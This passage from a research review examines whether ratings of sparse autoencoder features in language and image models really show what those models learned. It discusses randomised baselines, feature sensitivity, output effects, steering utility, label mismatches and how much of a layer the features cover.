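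Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness. The control had high entropy throughout, because noise also spreads a feature's activation over many tokens. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing has an entropy of 0, even though the model has to use context to compute the feature. Entropy is therefore most useful alongside a rating, because a feature with a clear pattern across many different tokens is better evidence of learning than a clear single-token feature.

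*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. One baseline kept the decoder directions at their random starting values. Another let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the encoder weights, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The baselines had an automated interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

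The baselines with a restricted decoder could still learn when each feature should fire, because their encoders were trained without that restriction. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that start, and so be far from random. The baseline with a fixed encoder is a harder test for ratings, because chance largely determines what each feature responds to. Its features resemble the random directions in the BERT study, which showed patterns about as often as neurons did.

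Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, many of them rare. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the features that produced the data.

Language models produced the interpretability scores in both studies, although Korznikov and colleagues also inspected activation patterns themselves. Nobody seems to have published a comparison in which people rated features from trained and randomised models without knowing which was which. Researchers could add this comparison to an ordinary rating study by mixing in features from an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model. They should report single-token features separately, because similar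 overall averages could hide a large difference among the other features.

### Whether the feature fires whenever the pattern occurs

Raters see only text on which a feature fired, so a feature that fires on one legal deadline in five can look as good as one that fires on all of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fire on relevant text without relying on written interpretations, which might be wrong.

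One study used 15 activating passages for each feature, including the ten with the strongest activation and five sampled in proportion to activation. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, read these and wrote ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new passages that activated it.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Interpretability and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24.

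Ten passages per feature is a small sample. A feature that fires on 70% of similar passages would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may fire more often than their scores indicate. Such a feature would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the evidence against the 23 is much stronger.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor passages. To check this, the researchers had people compare single passages with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where each passage came from.

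| Passage | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Real activating passage | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The generated passages did almost as well as the real ones. The difference has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points because there were so few real passages, but only one of the 62 was rated "unrelated". Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features themselves. At least one annotator was also an author of the paper, though hiding the source of each passage limits the possible bias.

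Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92–0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. Tian and colleagues found this trend in seven SAE designs, and it remained after they controlled for how often features fired. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a "maths" feature may not fire on algebra if the SAE also has an "algebra" feature.

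These results cover only features that fired often enough to supply 15 examples and that still fired when the researchers shortened the passages. These requirements excluded 51% of features in the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% in the largest. The test was also fairly easy, because the new passages closely resembled the examples. A rater's interpretation often covers a wider range of inputs, and the feature may miss many more of those. Anyone who wants to use a "harmful request" feature to detect harmful requests would need to test it on many kinds of them, even if its top examples are very clear.

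### What the feature does

Activating examples show what makes a feature fire, but not how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

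The researchers compared descriptions based on activating examples with two kinds based on the model's output. One kind used the feature's logit effects, and the other used the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature.

To test the descriptions, they had the model write one set of texts while they amplified the feature and one for each of two random features. A judge, GPT-4o mini, read the description and chose which of the three sets matched it, so it had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Descriptions based on output usually did better on this test, while those based on examples were usually better at predicting what makes the feature fire. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30%, and combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

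Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma Scope features, using descriptions that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different aspect, and they combine into a fuller meaning | 23% |
| The output description is broader | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

*From Input to Output* used different categories but also found that most features' inputs and outputs were related in some way, though they usually differed in meaning. A rater who saw only the inputs would therefore often miss part of a feature's meaning.

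Two features can also have clearly different triggers but nearly the same effect. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from an SAE trained on Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. When the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts, both raised the score of the word "aim" by similar amounts on average. The overall effects of the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.943. Raters would have good reason to interpret these features differently, but they could easily overestimate how much the features' roles differ.

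Some features have no examples to rate, but that doesn't show that they have no function. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and tried prompts based on the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. They got 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers to fire. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token, so it is unclear whether many of these features matter in ordinary text.

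### Whether interpretable features are good for steering

Researchers often choose an interpretable feature to steer a model, amplifying or suppressing the feature to change what the model writes. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

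For the interpretability score, a language model described features and predicted which new passages would activate them. To test steering, the researchers amplified 100 features per SAE while the language model followed ordinary instructions. A judge gave the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the intended concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

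The interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and close to zero or slightly negative among the least sparse, though each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs.

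Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This roughly doubled the average steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 out of 2. The correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, and its interval included zero.

They interpret this as a wider gap between interpretability and usefulness among the best steering features. A simpler possible reason is that the steering scores now came from the selected features, while the interpretability scores still described each SAE as a whole. The comparison could therefore miss a relationship between the selected features' own interpretability and how well they steered.

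The study is good evidence that an SAE's average interpretability only weakly predicts its average steering performance. It is weaker evidence about individual features, because it doesn't compare interpretable and uninterpretable features within the same SAE. The interpretability scores also came from a language model, and human ratings could correlate differently with steering performance.

An interpretation of a feature can be correct even if steering with that feature works poorly. Steering often pushes a feature well beyond its usual activation, and Ronge and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. Setting a feature to zero on text where it normally fires is a more direct test of what it contributes there.

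### Whether the feature matches the concept in its label

Ronge and colleagues tested features of Llama 3.1 whose labels came from a language model. Some features matched their labels. One labelled as expressing regret and sadness fired on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and amplifying it made the model continue a cheerful prompt about summer in a sad tone. A feature for phrases like "would have" made the model's answers more hypothetical.

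Other features responded to spelling. A feature labelled "Morocco" also fired on "morsel" and "morals". The feature that fired on both "coffee" and "coffin" seems to detect the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". If "coffin" is much rarer than "coffee" in the text that researchers search, a human rater could easily make the same mistake as the language model and give the feature the top score for consistency.

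One feature labelled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Another, labelled as referring to climate change, fired on about 97% of all tokens. A human rater would probably have noticed that from the activation density on the dashboard, but not from a handful of top examples.

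Different labels did not reliably indicate different behaviour. For each of five coffee features in one layer, the researchers chose ten terms that suited its label, such as "WiFi" for the feature about café culture. The intended feature was the most active for only two of the five sets. Conversely, three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but fired on different words and had different effects on the model's writing.

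Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these examples, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. A model wrote the labels, and a careful person might have written better ones. But human raters face the same problem, because examples that fit a concept may also fit a word, spelling or phrase that often occurs with it.

The study of image SAEs by Klotz and colleagues tested concept matches more systematically. For each concept that people had labelled in the images, such as "striped belly", the researchers looked for the feature, or small group of features, whose firings best matched the labels. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

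$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

If a feature fires on 80 images and 60 of them show a striped belly, its precision for striped bellies is 0.75. If 100 images show a striped belly in total, its sensitivity is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67.

A feature can get a good F1 score by responding to something that tends to accompany the concept, such as a background. The researchers therefore edited images to change one attribute and checked whether the matched features responded. Their score for this is

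$$\text{score} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

The score is the average change in firing for features matched to an added attribute, minus the same average for features matched to a removed attribute, where switching on counts as +1 and switching off as −1. If adding an attribute switches its features on in 60% of pairs and removing one switches its features off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The maximum is 2, and features that the edits don't affect score 0.

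To check their measures, the researchers also applied them to an untrained SAE. The F1 score fell clearly and the editing score fell almost to zero, but a published monosemanticity score, based on how similar a feature's activating images are, hardly changed. Human ratings of internal consistency may have the same weakness, since raters also judge how alike the activating examples are.

SAEs whose features matched labels well did not always respond well to edited images. For one SAE design on bird images, the match improved as the SAE grew, but the editing score peaked early and then dropped sharply. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend SAEs of moderate size. No one rated the features in their study, so it doesn't show whether features that people find clear do better on edited images.

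### How much of the model the ratings cover

Even if every feature had a correct interpretation, the SAE might leave out much of what the model does. Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with their main SAE's reconstruction, which kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. They warn that this does not mean 79% of the model is explained, because the remainder may consist of a very large number of rare features, and some of the features they found were not interpretable.

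An average rating can also give too little weight to the most active features. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs by having a language model rank three passages by a feature's activation, using only the feature's explanation. The model got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest average share of activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. The gap between the two groups is small overall but was 5–6 percentage points for two common SAE designs. In those SAEs, averaging over features would make the SAE's activity look somewhat more interpretable than it is.

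### The case for ratings

None of this shows that raters were wrong about the patterns they saw. Researchers introduced ratings to find out whether SAEs give people units they can read. In the 2023 Anthropic study, features scored much higher than neurons, which is good evidence that SAEs do so for the study's one-layer model. The results from randomised models are compatible with raters being right because, as Heap and colleagues point out, an SAE might quite accurately describe the simple things that a random network does. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

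Readable features are enough for some purposes. Someone who uses a feature to find passages about deadlines can check the passages directly, so it hardly matters whether the language model uses that feature when it writes. Wang and colleagues expect feature descriptions to remain useful for work such as filtering data, despite the weak link to steering.

Researchers who want to say more about the model can add causal tests, as Bricken and colleagues did. They checked which tokens features promoted, set features to zero to measure how much the model's predictions changed, and fixed features at high values to see what text the model produced. SAE training doesn't use the weights the model applies after the activations the SAE is trained on, so if a feature that activates on Arabic script also makes Arabic text more likely, that is evidence about the model and not just about patterns in the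 data.

This defence works best when researchers run the causal tests on the same random features that people rated. Tests on a few famous features can support some interpretations, but those features are often unusually clear. A random sample would show how often highly rated features have the expected effect, and with a large enough sample, researchers could also check whether low-rated features have it less often.

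The table lists claims that researchers might make about a highly rated feature or SAE, and the evidence they would need.

| Claim | Does a high rating support it? | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| People can recognise a pattern in the examples | Yes, if independent raters agree | Intruder trials with new examples |
| The interpretation fits most of the feature's firings | Only if the examples represent all firings | Score the interpretation on random firings |
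| The model learned the pattern in training | Weakly, especially for single-token features | Blind ratings of features from randomised copies of the model |
| The feature fires whenever the pattern occurs | No | Measure how often it fires on new passages that fit |
| The feature detects the concept, not a word or something that accompanies it | Partly | Passages that use the same words in other senses, or edits that change only the concept |
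| The feature's effects match its interpretation | No, if raters saw only inputs | Set the feature to zero or amplify it, and compare the effects with a prediction made beforehand |
| The feature is useful for steering | Weakly at best | Steer with that feature at several strengths and check the text for fluency |
| The SAE's features account for most of what the layer does | No | Replace the layer's activity with the reconstruction, and weight ratings by activation |
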